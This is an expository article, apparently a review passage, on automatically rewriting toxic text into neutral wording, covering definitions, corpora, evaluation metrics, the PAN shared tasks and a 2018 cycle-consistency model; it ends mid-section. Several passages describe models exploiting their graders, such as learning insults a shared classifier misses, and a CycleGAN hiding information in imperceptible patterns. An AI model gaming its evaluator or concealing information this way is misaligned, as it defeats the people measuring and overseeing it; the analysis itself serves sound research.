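# Automatic rewriting of toxic text into neutral wording: methods, failures and measurement

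## What it means to rewrite toxic text

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of rude, insulting or hateful text into neutral wording that keeps what the writer had to say. It is a form of text style transfer, in which a program changes the wording of a sentence but keeps its meaning. The first work on it came from IBM Research. Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, had in mind readers who would rather see a polite version of a post than a gap where a filter has removed it, and writers who might accept a civil wording if their post would otherwise be blocked. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that automatic systems in a 2025 shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same data, still fell well short of human rewriters, especially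 in languages with little training data.

Suppose a reader of a local newspaper comments, "Only an idiot would close the library on Saturdays." A program might rewrite this as "Closing the library on Saturdays is a bad decision", which drops the insult and keeps the complaint. It might instead return "The library is closed on Saturdays", which is civil but no longer shows that the writer objects. Or it might return "Only a person of very limited intelligence would close the library on Saturdays", which contains no rude words but still calls somebody stupid.

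A rewrite has to be neutral in style, keep the content of the original and be fluent. Early rewrites often were not fluent. Melnyk and colleagues' system passed a toxicity classifier (a model that gives the probability that a text is toxic) on more than 99% of test sentences, but it often replaced swear words with "big", as in "what big century are you living in?" A rewrite can also be neutral and grammatical but change the meaning. A later model by Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, turned "dubya was a moron", a remark about George W. Bush, into "dubya was a republican".

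### A formal definition

Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, put the three demands into mathematical form. They assume a function σ that takes a text and returns its style label, toxic or neutral; a function δ that takes two texts and returns their similarity in meaning, between 0 and 1; and a function ψ that returns the fluency of a text, also between 0 and 1. A detoxification model takes a toxic text *x* and produces a text *y* such that

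- σ(*y*) = neutral, where σ(*x*) = toxic;
- δ(*x*, *y*) ≥ t_δ;
- ψ(*y*) ≥ t_ψ.

The designer chooses the tolerance thresholds t_δ and t_ψ. Training then means maximizing the probability of suitable outputs, given the input, within those three constraints.

The similarity threshold has to be below 1. "Only an idiot would close the library" criticizes both the decision and whoever made it, and removing the insult removes the second criticism. If δ equals 1 only for texts with exactly the same meaning, a threshold of 1 admits only sentences as insulting as the original, all of which σ rejects. Dale and colleagues accordingly ask for as much of the content "as required for the task" and do not specify a threshold. Their definition of parallel data, in which each toxic text is paired with a neutral rewrite, requires δ = 1 for every pair, which is stricter than this reasoning allows. In practice,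 researchers accept pairs that come close.

A single number for lost meaning also cannot distinguish losing the contempt, which the task requires, from losing the complaint, which ruins the rewrite. Other kinds of style transfer allow much larger losses. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (Toshevska and Gievska, 2021) illustrates sentiment transfer by changing a restaurant's "horrible staff" to "awesome staff", which reverses the review. A person whose complaint was turned into praise would have good reason to reject the rewrite. Dale and colleagues cite a system for changing male into female writing that replaced a beard with hair and a Viking with a mermaid. They argue that detoxification needs to preserve meaning more closely.

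### Kinds of offensive language

The definition relies on the function σ to determine what counts as toxic, which is the hardest question. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity broadly, as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation.

Profanity is swearing or obscene language, as in the Reddit sentence "what a f\*\*king circus this is", which attacks no one in particular. Incivility is a disrespectful manner of speaking, with or without swearing, as in "blaming trudeau and the government is just stupid", which rudely dismisses an opinion. An insult attacks a person or a group, as when a commenter calls a politician the "most incompetent buffoon ever elected". *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson,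 Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. One of its examples is a tweet that describes everyone in the United States who is not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant as "foreign filth".

These categories overlap, and vocabulary is a poor guide to them. Davidson and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from a public lexicon of hate speech and had at least three people judge each one. By majority vote, only 5% were hate speech, 76% were offensive but not hateful, and most of the rest were neither. Profane sentences can also be friendly. Their classifier wrongly flagged a tweet that praises an openly queer performer and begins "He's a damn good actor", probably because it contains the words "gay" and "queer". Melnyk and colleagues set out to repair "offensive" tweets, including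 "i 'm back bite\*\*s!!!", which looks more like a greeting than an attack.

A sentence can also be demeaning while using only polite words. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) reports an example from *Civil Comments*, a collection of comments from news sites. A comment containing the words "Who would read a book by a woman" has no swear word but a toxicity score of 0.83 out of 1, while a comment asking why someone had assumed that the nurses in a story were women scored 0.0. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) calls hostility without a slur or profanity "implicit abuse", and friendly swearing "non-abusive use of keywords". A program can replace a swear word, but replacing a word would not fix the remark about women's books, because the idea itself is offensive. Melnyk and colleagues conceded that the methods of 2018 worked well only where changing or removing a few words solved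 the problem.

People do not agree on the boundaries either. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments, and even when all of them found a comment toxic, they differed over whether it was, say, a threat or an insult. Researchers therefore choose definitions that suit their purpose. In *Towards A Friendly Online Community*, Tran, Zhang and Soleymani (2020) count a sentence as offensive if it contains any of 1,580 listed words. This rule is easy to check but misses implicit abuse. Neutral text needs a definition too, since it need not be agreeable. Under the instructions for judging Wikipedia comments in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), disagreement, criticism of an edit or an argument, and firm but civil language do not count as personal attacks. By that standard, "Closing the library on Saturdays is a bad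 decision" is acceptable.

### What rewriting is not

Detection identifies toxic text without changing it. A classifier labels a message as toxic, while a span detector marks the offending words. *You Only Prompt Once* (2023) treats both tasks as separate from rewriting. Deleting a message also removes any legitimate point it made. Deleting only the offensive words preserves more of the content but leaves sentences ungrammatical. When Tran and colleagues tried this, the sentences' average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts them, rose from 458 to 1,260.

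Another response to a toxic message is to reply to it. *A feast for trolls* (2021) studies such replies, known as counternarratives, which leave the original message unchanged. Rewriting attributes new words to the message's author, so Dale and colleagues recommend that software suggest edits and never make them without the user's consent.

"Detoxification" can also mean making a language model less likely to produce toxic text, which regularly causes confusion. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) points out that any non-toxic continuation of a prompt will do for that task, whereas a rewriter has to preserve a particular message. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) combines the two by rewriting toxic passages in the training data to obtain a less toxic model.

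### The basic model types

Nearly every system in this field combines a few standard components.

A text classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each possible label. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, built one for personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They represented each comment by the words or short runs of characters in it, and character runs worked better, probably because they are less affected by deliberate misspellings. They trained the model to predict the share of human raters who would call a comment an attack, so if seven out of ten did, the target was 0.7. It did about as well as the pooled judgement of three raters. Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, goes out of service after 31 December 2026, which will make published results that depend on it hard to reproduce.

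An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a word or sentence so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is an estimate of δ. Laugier and colleagues compared "just like the rest of the marxist idiots" with a person's rewrite about people who follow Karl Marx's doctrine. The two sentences share only one word, but their similarity was 65%. The similarity between the "buffoon" insult and a useless rewrite, "you could find out more about it", was 16%.

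A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It generates a passage by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The same probabilities can also be used to judge existing text, since a sentence full of improbable words is often clumsy. Today's large language models work this way and also follow instructions. *Text Detoxification* (2025) prompts the model to remove or replace insults, threats, impolite expressions and even "politically sensitive material", while preserving the original viewpoint and emotional tone. When a comment is angry, preserving its tone conflicts with removing its insults and impolite expressions.

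A masked language model predicts missing words from the words on both sides. BERT, the best-known example, could take the library comment with "idiot" blanked out and suggest nouns that fit. It is trained to predict plausible words, whether or not they are polite, so its top suggestion may well be another insult unless the designer penalises insults.

An encoder-decoder processes the whole sentence. The encoder converts the input into vectors, and the decoder, itself a language model, uses them to produce the output one token at a time. A mechanism called attention gives more weight to different input words at each step. Machine translation made this design popular, and it would suit detoxification just as well with enough pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. Training would raise the probability of the neutral sentence given its toxic partner.

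### Corpora without pairs

In 2018 Melnyk and colleagues knew of no dataset that paired toxic sentences with neutral rewrites. Paired data did exist for other styles. Toshevska and Gievska list 21,075 lines of Shakespeare with modern paraphrases, and more than 100,000 informal sentences that paid workers had made formal. Collecting neutral rewrites of toxic text in the same way proved difficult. Laugier and colleagues asked five crowdworkers to rewrite each of 500 toxic sentences. In 427 of the 2,500 answers (17%), the worker changed the sentence and did not declare the task impossible. Some comments had no content to preserve once the toxicity was removed, and the workers' rewrites were hard to check.

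Unmatched text was plentiful by comparison, because people studying detection had already gathered and labelled it. Wulczyn and colleagues had a corpus of 63 million Wikipedia talk-page comments and had at least ten people judge each comment in a subset of 115,737. Attacks made up only 0.9% of a random sample, so the researchers added comments from around the time Wikipedia blocked a user for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those were attacks. They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over the entire corpus. *Civil Comments* became available when the company behind the commenting software closed in 2017 and released its archive. Borkan and colleagues describe 1.8 million of its comments, of which raters found 8% toxic.

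To create training data for rewriting, researchers split long comments into sentences, since a toxic comment may contain several harmless ones. They then sort the sentences into toxic and harmless, usually with a classifier.

| Source of text | Who built the corpus | How they sorted it | Toxic sentences | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Melnyk and colleagues | classifier of Davidson and colleagues | 58,642 | 1,962,224 |
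| Reddit | Melnyk and colleagues | the same classifier | 224,319 | 7,096,473 |
| Reddit | Tran and colleagues | list of 1,580 words | about 350,000 | about 7 million |
| Wikipedia talk pages | Dale and colleagues | human labels, then a classifier | 154,771 | 154,771 |
| *Civil Comments* | Laugier and colleagues | classifier score above 0.9 or below 0.1 | 90,293 | 5,653,785 |

The figures for Melnyk and colleagues and for Laugier and colleagues cover only the training sets. Strict cut-offs like those for *Civil Comments* produce fewer examples but label them more accurately. The classifier used for *Civil Comments* had a precision of 0.95, so nearly everything it called toxic was toxic, and a recall of 0.38, so it missed most of the toxic text. There were millions of sentences to choose from, so this still left 90,000 good examples, which were enough.

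When a classifier sorts comments into toxic and non-toxic sets, its errors carry over into the training data. The classifier behind the Twitter and Reddit corpora was right about 90% of the time overall, but it missed almost 40% of hate speech, especially where no familiar slur appeared. The Wikipedia data also lean towards open rudeness, but because of the kinds of comments they contain. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) counts 12,140 comments labelled "obscene" and 11,304 labelled "insult", against 2,117 labelled "identity hate" and 689 labelled "threat", with some comments carrying several labels. A system trained on such data gets many examples of swearing and name-calling but rather few of quiet contempt. The toxic and non-toxic sets also differ in sentiment, since toxic comments tend to be negative. Laugier and colleagues suspect that this is why their model sometimes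 turned an attack into support where a person would have written a polite disagreement.

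## How a rewrite is scored

Researchers score a rewrite's style, content and fluency separately, and most then combine the scores into one. Programs do most of the scoring. When Dale and colleagues compared twelve systems on 10,000 toxic sentences, the systems produced 120,000 rewrites, too many for a few people to read.

### Style accuracy

The standard way to measure style is to run a toxicity classifier on the rewrites. Suppose it gives four rewrites probabilities of 0.97, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.20 of being neutral. Laugier and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5, which would count three of the four as successes, a style accuracy of 75%. The average of the four probabilities is lower, at 0.655, mainly because the borderline rewrite counts as 0.55 instead of as a full success.

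Laugier and colleagues graded rewrites with the same classifier that had sorted their training sentences. A model can then learn to write insults that the classifier misses and still get a high style accuracy. Dale and colleagues divided about two million labelled comments from Jigsaw competitions into two parts and trained a classifier on each. One classifier helped their system choose among candidate rewrites, and the other only graded the results. This stops a system from exploiting errors specific to its grader, but both classifiers learned from the same kind of labels and probably share some errors.

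Only 82% of the 427 rewrites that Laugier and colleagues obtained from crowdworkers passed their classifier. Some workers may have left the rudeness in, and the classifier may have misjudged other rewrites, so a system with a style accuracy of 95% is not necessarily more civil than a person.

### Content preservation

The oldest measures of content count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on the share of the output's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in a comparison text. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, then

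BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where b is 1 unless the output is shorter than the comparison text, in which case b falls below 1 and lowers the score. The comparison text can be the toxic original or a reference, meaning a rewrite by a person.

The rewrite "Closing the library on Saturdays is a bad decision" shares four of its nine words with the library comment, "Only an idiot would close the library on Saturdays". It also shares three of its eight word pairs, two of its seven triples and one of its six runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of 0.30. "Only an expert would close the library on Saturdays" praises the decision but scores 0.66, because only one word has changed. Low scores are no more reliable. On the 0 to 100 scale that Laugier and colleagues use, the paraphrase about people who follow Karl Marx's doctrine scores 3.4, only slightly above the 2.3 for the useless rewrite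 of the "buffoon" insult.

A related measure, chrF, compares runs of characters. "Close" and "closing" share the letters "clos", so a changed word ending lowers the score less than it does under BLEU, but a synonym with a different spelling still gets almost no credit. The version called chrF1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the output's character runs that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output.

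Embedding similarity avoids this problem because it does not depend on shared spelling. For two texts with the vectors **u** and **v**, it is

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|).

An embedding similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Laugier and colleagues took 1,000 restaurant and business reviews that people had rewritten to express the opposite sentiment. The average similarity was 80.2% between a review and its own rewrite, and 36.8% between a review and a rewrite of a different review. A score of 40% on this material would therefore be barely higher than the average for mismatched pairs. The pairs that averaged 80.2% expressed opposite opinions, so even a high score doesn't show that a rewrite kept the original's opinion. Embedding similarity mostly measures whether two texts are about the same thing.

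### Fluency

If p is the probability that a language model gives each token, the perplexity of a text of N tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ).

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, the same as if ten tokens were equally likely each time. The value depends on the language model and on how it divides text into tokens, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Laugier and colleagues adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to news comments before using it to measure perplexity. Ordinary civil comments had a perplexity of 6.6 and the crowdworkers' rewrites 9.2. The researchers took this as a sign that the rewrites were of doubtful quality. They may be right, but an unusual and well-written sentence also has a high perplexity.

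Dale and colleagues instead used an acceptability classifier, which gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. A surprising sentence can score well as long as it is grammatical.

A more recent option is XCOMET, a neural network built to grade translations. Its inputs are the source, the translation and a reference translation. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, apply it to detoxification by treating the toxic comment as the source, the system's output as the translation and a person's rewrite as the reference. They recommend XCOMET-lite, a compressed version that keeps over 95% of the performance of the largest, 10.7-billion-parameter model while using 60% less computation.

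XCOMET was built to judge whether a translation is faithful as well as whether it reads well, so a "fluency" score from it is partly a content score. Protasov and colleagues test a joint score that drops the separate similarity measure and uses XCOMET for both similarity and fluency. The label "fluency" can therefore refer to quite different measures. The TextDetox project website describes fluency as inverse perplexity, but neither of the project's two most recent competitions computed it that way.

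### Joint scores and trivial baselines

To rank systems, researchers usually want one number. Dale and colleagues multiply the three scores of each sentence and then average the products over all n sentences:

J = (1/n) × Σ (styleᵢ × contentᵢ × fluencyᵢ).

All three scores lie between 0 and 1, so a sentence that fails completely in one respect adds nothing to the total. Laugier and colleagues work in the opposite order. They average each quantity over the whole test set and then take the geometric mean of the averages:

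GM = ∛(ACC × SIM × 1/PPL),

where ACC is style accuracy and SIM is embedding similarity. Perplexity enters as 1/PPL because lower values are better.

The order matters. Suppose a system produces two outputs. One is harmless but keeps little of the original's meaning, and scores 1 for style, 0.2 for content and 1 for fluency. The other repeats the insult word for word and scores 0, 1 and 1.

| | Style | Content | Fluency | Product |
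|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but unrelated | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Insult repeated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | **0.10** if averaged last, **0.30** if averaged first |

Neither output is usable. Averaging the two outputs' products gives 0.10, while multiplying their average scores gives 0.30, because the good style of one output makes up for the bad style of the other. Taking the cube root then raises 0.30 to 0.67.

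Laugier and colleagues tested two worthless rewriting strategies on real comments. One returns the toxic comment unchanged, and the other returns a random civil comment.

| Output | Style accuracy | Similarity to the original | Perplexity | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the toxic comment | 0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0.005 |
| Random civil comment | 100% | 20.0% | 6.6 | 0.311 |
| Crowdworkers' rewrites | 82.0% | 73.8% | 9.2 | 0.404 |

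Copying the toxic comment unchanged gets the best possible content score but removes no toxicity, while returning a random civil comment gets the best possible style score but ignores what the writer said. Both also have better perplexity than the crowdworkers' rewrites, because they consist of ordinary comments by real people. Reporting only content, style or perplexity could therefore make a useless system look excellent.

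The geometric mean gives the copy a low score but not the random comment, which gets about three-quarters of the crowdworkers' score and beats two trained systems in the same comparison. Much of the closeness to the crowdworkers' score is due to the cube root, which shrinks the ratio between scores. Without it, the random comments score 0.030, less than half the crowdworkers' 0.066. J is stricter, because an output with a similarity of 0.2 cannot contribute more than 0.2.

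J can also give the same score to systems that fail in different ways. If fluency is perfect, a system that removes every insult but loses half the content of each comment has a J of 0.5, as does one that preserves all the content but leaves half of the comments fully toxic. A moderator is unlikely to consider the two equally good, so the component scores have to be reported along with J.

### The rules of the PAN shared task

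PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, held a detoxification task in nine languages in 2024 and in fifteen in 2025. Each language had 600 toxic test sentences, with human rewrites as references. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) and *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) set out the rules. Like J, both editions average the products of three scores, but they compute the scores differently.

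| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | probability that the output is neutral | the same, but 0 if the output is more toxic than the input, and 1 if it is at least as neutral as the reference |
| Content | cosine of input and output | 0.4 × cosine of input and output + 0.6 × cosine of output and reference |
| Fluency | chrF1 of output and reference | XCOMET-lite on input, output and reference |

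The probabilities come from a multilingual classifier that the 2024 organisers trained on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts per language. The cosines come from LaBSE, a multilingual encoder.

Protasov and colleagues, several of whom helped run the competition, identify flaws in the 2024 rules. The fluency score, chrF1, measured how closely the output's spelling resembled one particular reference rather than how fluent it was, so a faithful, well-written output lost marks if it used other words. The style score did not account for how toxic the input had been, and it depended heavily on the classifier's calibration.

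The 2025 style rule gives full marks to an output that is as neutral as the reference, whatever its wording. This helps where the classifier is biased. Suppose it gives a faultless reference only a 60% chance of being neutral because the text mentions gay people. An output at 60% then scores 1 instead of 0.6. The drawback is that if the person who wrote the reference left in a mild insult, an output with a similar insult can also get full marks. Between the two limits, the score is presumably the classifier's probability, because neither paper gives a separate formula for that case.

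The overview of the 2025 task does not state the weights for the two similarities. The values of 0.4 for similarity to the toxic original and 0.6 for similarity to the reference come from Protasov and colleagues, who give the reference more weight because closeness to the original can mislead when a sentence needs a lot of rewording. The published English results fit these weights. If *s* is the similarity between a toxic comment and its reference, a copy of the comment should score 0.4 + 0.6*s* and the reference itself 0.6 + 0.4*s*. The actual averages were 0.892 and 0.928, and both give *s* = 0.82. A person's careful rewrite therefore scores only 0.036 higher on content than a verbatim copy, so telling them apart depends mostly on the style score.

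An example with invented numbers shows how the 2025 rules work. The input is "Only an idiot would close the library on Saturdays", the reference is "Closing the library on Saturdays is a bad decision", and a system produces "It makes no sense to close the library on Saturdays".

1. The classifier gives the input a probability of 0.05 of being neutral, the output 0.90 and the reference 0.96. The output is less toxic than the input but not quite as neutral as the reference, so the style score is 0.90.
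2. The cosine is 0.80 between input and output and 0.90 between output and reference. The content score is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.86.
3. XCOMET-lite returns 0.90 for fluency.
4. The product is 0.90 × 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.70, which goes into the average with the products for the other sentences.

If the output had reached 0.96 on the classifier, the style score would have risen to 1 and the product to 0.77. If the system had written "Only a complete moron would close the library on Saturdays", with a probability of 0.03, the product would have been 0. Under the 2024 rules, the original output would have had the same style score of 0.90, a content score of 0.80 and, say, a chrF1 of 0.50. The product would then have been 0.36, about half the original score.

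Results from the two years are therefore not comparable, even though the organisers reused the test sentences for the nine original languages. Copying the English input unchanged got a J of 0.061 in 2024 and 0.353 in 2025. A copy does not get zero for style because its toxicity has not risen, and it does well on the other two scores. The J of the human-written English references rose much less, from 0.711 to 0.822, so the gap between a copy and the references shrank from 0.65 to 0.47. A copy's score also varies by language, and in German it was 0.572 in 2025. A J of 0.6 is barely better than a copy in German, but in English it is more than halfway from a copy's score to that of the references.

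### Asking people

Human raters also judge style, content and fluency, but studies ask for these ratings in different ways. Laugier and colleagues had five crowdworkers rate each rewrite of 100 toxic comments from 1 to 5 on the three criteria and on overall quality. They called a rewrite successful if it scored at least 4 on every criterion. A rewrite with scores of 5, 5 and 3 therefore fails, even though its average is higher than that of a rewrite with three 4s. The formal definition of detoxification uses thresholds in a similar way.

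Dale and colleagues used a coarser scale, with 0 for bad, 0.5 for partially acceptable and 1 for fully acceptable. Their five annotators, all language-technology researchers, first held a practice round to agree on what the grades meant. The team picked 200 source sentences by hand, leaving out those that made no sense. The annotators often disagreed, most of all about content, so three of them graded each rewrite and the team averaged their grades. It then multiplied the three averages for each sentence, as in the automatic J.

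For PAN 2024 the organisers hired crowdworkers to judge 100 sentences per language, and the final ranking rested on their answers. The automatic scores had been open to everyone during the competition, and Dementieva and colleagues suspected that some teams had tuned their systems to them. Crowdworkers had to get at least 65% right on 20 training tasks and again on 10 examination tasks, and anyone who rushed through three pages in a row, in under 15 seconds each, was out for good. They answered three kinds of question:

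- Which of two texts is more toxic, the original or the rewrite? The texts appeared in random order. The rewrite got 1 if the worker chose the original, 0 if the worker chose the rewrite and 0.5 if the worker chose neither.
- Do the two texts mean the same? Yes counted as 1 and no as 0.
- Is this text intelligible and correct? Workers judged each text on its own and answered yes (1), partially (0.5) or no (0). The rewrite got 1 if it did at least as well as the original and 0 otherwise.

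The organisers gave more weight to workers with a better record and multiplied the three results, as in the automatic score.

People find it easier to compare two texts than to place one on a scale, but the comparison measures improvement rather than neutrality. "Only a silly person would close the library on Saturdays" is less offensive than the version with "idiot" and would probably get full marks for style, although it still insults somebody. On the scale of Dale and colleagues it might get 0.5. The yes/no question about meaning leaves each worker to set their own threshold for similarity. For example, one pair in the instructions replaces a vulgar insult with "an unpleasant person", and the worker has to decide whether that is the same claim said politely or a weaker one. The fluency rule is lenient, since a rewrite of a garbled post can be just as garbled and still get 1.

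Under this protocol, an exact copy of the toxic comment should get 0.5 for style, because neither text is more toxic, and 1 for both meaning and fluency. Its joint score is then 0.5, so a system that scores 0.5 may be no better than one that copies its input.

In 2025 the organisers replaced the crowdworkers with LLM judges, as Dementieva and colleagues describe in that year's overview. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, on human answers from earlier competitions. One compares the toxicity of two texts and the other judges whether they mean the same. Their attempt to train a fluency judge failed because 11,295 of the 12,279 training examples had the positive label, and the models learned to give that answer every time. The organisers therefore kept XCOMET-lite for fluency. A copy of the English input scored 0.5 for toxicity, 1 for meaning and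 0.739 for fluency, which multiply to 0.37.

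## Learning from unmatched toxic and civil text

When a model trains on matched pairs, a program can compare each of its rewrites with a correct one. Unmatched collections of toxic and civil text contain no correct rewrites, but the original sentences can serve as answers instead. The model rewrites a sentence in the other style, then rewrites its own output back. The result should match the original sentence, a requirement known as cycle consistency. If it does, the intermediate version must have kept enough information to recover the original.

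A model could also meet the requirement by copying every sentence unchanged, so something else has to push the middle version towards the other style. Melnyk and colleagues used a classifier for this in 2018, and Laugier and colleagues did it without one in 2021.

### A loop with a classifier in it

The 2018 model has an encoder, a decoder with attention and a classifier. The encoder takes a sentence and a label for its style, offensive or not, and the decoder takes a label for the style it should produce. The same model rewrites text in both directions.

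Each comparison in the loop produces a loss of the form −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. In the example below, x is the sentence "what a f\*\*king circus this is", s is its style and s′ is the other style. E is the encoder, p_G is a probability from the decoder and p_C is a probability from the classifier. The finished model produced the rewrite, but the probabilities are invented.

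1. The decoder gets the label "offensive" and tries to reproduce x. The reconstruction loss is −log p_G(x | E(x, s), s). If the decoder gives the sentence a probability of 0.50, the loss is 0.69.
2. The classifier tries to label x correctly. The loss on original data is −log p_C(s | x). A probability of 0.97 for "offensive" gives 0.03.
3. The decoder gets the label "not offensive" and writes x′, "what a big circus this is". The transfer loss is −log p_C(s′ | x′). A probability of 0.98 for "not offensive" gives 0.02.
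4. The encoder takes x′, and the decoder, with the label "offensive" again, tries to recover x. The back-transfer loss is −log p_G(x | E(x′, s′), s). A probability of 0.60 gives 0.51.
5. The classifier checks the style of the recovered sentence, x″. The loss is −log p_C(s | x″), and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.05.

The five losses, weighted equally, add up to 1.30. Training adjusts the three parts together to lower the average total over both collections.

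The reconstruction loss gives the decoder much more training in producing real sentences, and the transfer loss stops the model from just copying its input. The back-transfer loss penalises a model that rewrites every insult as the same harmless phrase, because the original can't be recovered from that phrase. The style check on the recovered sentence stops back-transfer from producing neutral text.

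Melnyk and colleagues call their classifier "collaborative" because it trains on the decoder's rewrites as well as the original labelled sentences. Each rewrite is labelled with its intended style, so if the decoder leaves an insult in a rewrite meant to be civil, the classifier is trained to treat that insult as acceptable. Only the loss on the original sentences counteracts this.

Most earlier systems used adversarial classifiers, or discriminators, trained to distinguish the decoder's output from real text. *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) was the 2018 team's baseline. Its encoder compresses a sentence into a single vector that should hold the content but not the style. Discriminators then compare groups of sentences, so that negative reviews the model has made positive should be indistinguishable, as a group, from real positive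 reviews. The model does not translate the rewritten sentences back. The method assumes that the two collections have the same mix of content and differ only in style. This is doubtful for toxic and civil comments, because people tend to be rude and polite about different things. Matching the groups could therefore change a comment's topic as well as its tone.

### What the 2018 model achieved

Melnyk and colleagues trained on their Twitter and Reddit collections, in which neutral sentences outnumber offensive ones by more than 30 to 1. They were not concerned about the imbalance because they only needed good output in the non-offensive direction. All the sentences had between 2 and 15 words, and a placeholder replaced any word that occurred fewer than 20 times on Twitter or 70 times on Reddit.

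They tested both systems on 7,734 offensive tweets and 30,583 offensive Reddit sentences. They measured content preservation as the cosine similarity between word-based vectors of the original and rewritten sentences, and calculated perplexity with a language model trained on the non-offensive sentences.

| Test data | System | Style accuracy | Content preservation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
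| Reddit | Shen and colleagues | 87.7% | 0.894 | 93.6 |
| Reddit | Melnyk and colleagues | 99.5% | 0.933 | 115.8 |
| Twitter | Shen and colleagues | 95.4% | 0.891 | 91.0 |
| Twitter | Melnyk and colleagues | 99.6% | 0.947 | 162.8 |

The new model scored higher than the older system on style and content but lower on fluency. Its style accuracy is probably inflated, because the same classifier sorted the training data and scored the output. The content scores are hard to interpret, because the older system averaged about 0.89 even though it often replaced most of a sentence. It turned "for f\*\*k sake, first world problems are the worst" into "for the money, are one different countries". The new model's content score was only 0.04 higher, but its rewrite of that sentence was far better: "for hell sake, first world problems are the worst".

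The model also trained faster. It gave good results after one pass through the Reddit data or five through the Twitter data, while the baseline trained for three days. But the comparison relies on three automatic measures and a few printed examples, with no human ratings. Some of those examples are poor. In one, the model changed "i hope they pay out the a\*\*" to "i hope they pay out the state", which removes the profanity but makes no sense.

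### Why swear words turned into "big"

The perplexity was high because the model replaced swear words almost everywhere with the same few harmless words, most often "big". Besides "what a big circus this is", it wrote "life is so big cheap to some people" and "you 're big pathetic", which is still an insult.

Melnyk and colleagues report the mistake without explaining it, but their objective rewards it. The table compares three possible rewrites of the circus sentence, again with invented probabilities. Only two of the five losses differ much between the rewrites.

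| Middle version | Transfer loss | Back-transfer loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swear word left in | 3.51 | 0.11 | 3.62 |
| "what a circus this is" | 0.02 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| "what a big circus this is" | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Leaving the swear word in makes the original sentence easy to reconstruct, but the output fails the classifier. Deleting it passes the classifier, and most people would call the result the best of the three, but the decoder then has to infer that there was a swear word between "a" and "circus". Replacing it with "big" preserves its position. If the model always uses "big" for the same swear word, it can learn to reverse the change almost mechanically. A careful human editor might write "complete" in one sentence and "really" in another, which reads better but is harder to reverse.

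Image models also hide information in this way. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a model trained with a cycle-consistency loss to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. A white roof with black dots became a plain grey area on the map, yet the reconstructed photograph had every dot in place. The model had encoded the dots in the map as a pattern too faint to see, and ordinary JPEG compression of the map was enough to destroy the reconstruction. The model needed this hidden pattern because a map holds less information than a photograph. A neutral sentence likewise has no natural place for the information that its author swore, and because text has no faint pixels, a model has to encode that information in a visible word.

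This explanation holds only if the back-transfer error can influence how the decoder writes the middle version. The usual training method traces errors backwards through small adjustments, so it cannot pass through the all-or-nothing choice of a word. Shen and colleagues solve this by passing on a weighted mixture of word vectors instead of a single word. The 2018 transfer loss can train the decoder only through some method of this kind, and the back-transfer loss presumably uses the same one.

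The objective also does not directly measure whether the middle version is good English. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators*, argue that a yes-or-no classifier sometimes gives too little information to teach fluent writing. They replaced it with a language model trained on sentences in the target style. Because a language model gives every word a probability, it can identify which word is wrong, such as "cheap" after "so big". This improved on the method of Shen and colleagues in most comparisons, although the tasks were sentiment, simple ciphers and translation between related languages. However, language models give higher probabilities to short sentences, so Yang and colleagues had to fix the length of the output to match the input.

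### Damaging the input on purpose

A decoder with attention can reproduce a sentence by copying it word for word, without using the style label. The reconstruction loss therefore may not have taught the 2018 decoder what civil sentences look like, even though the decoder had millions of them to reproduce.

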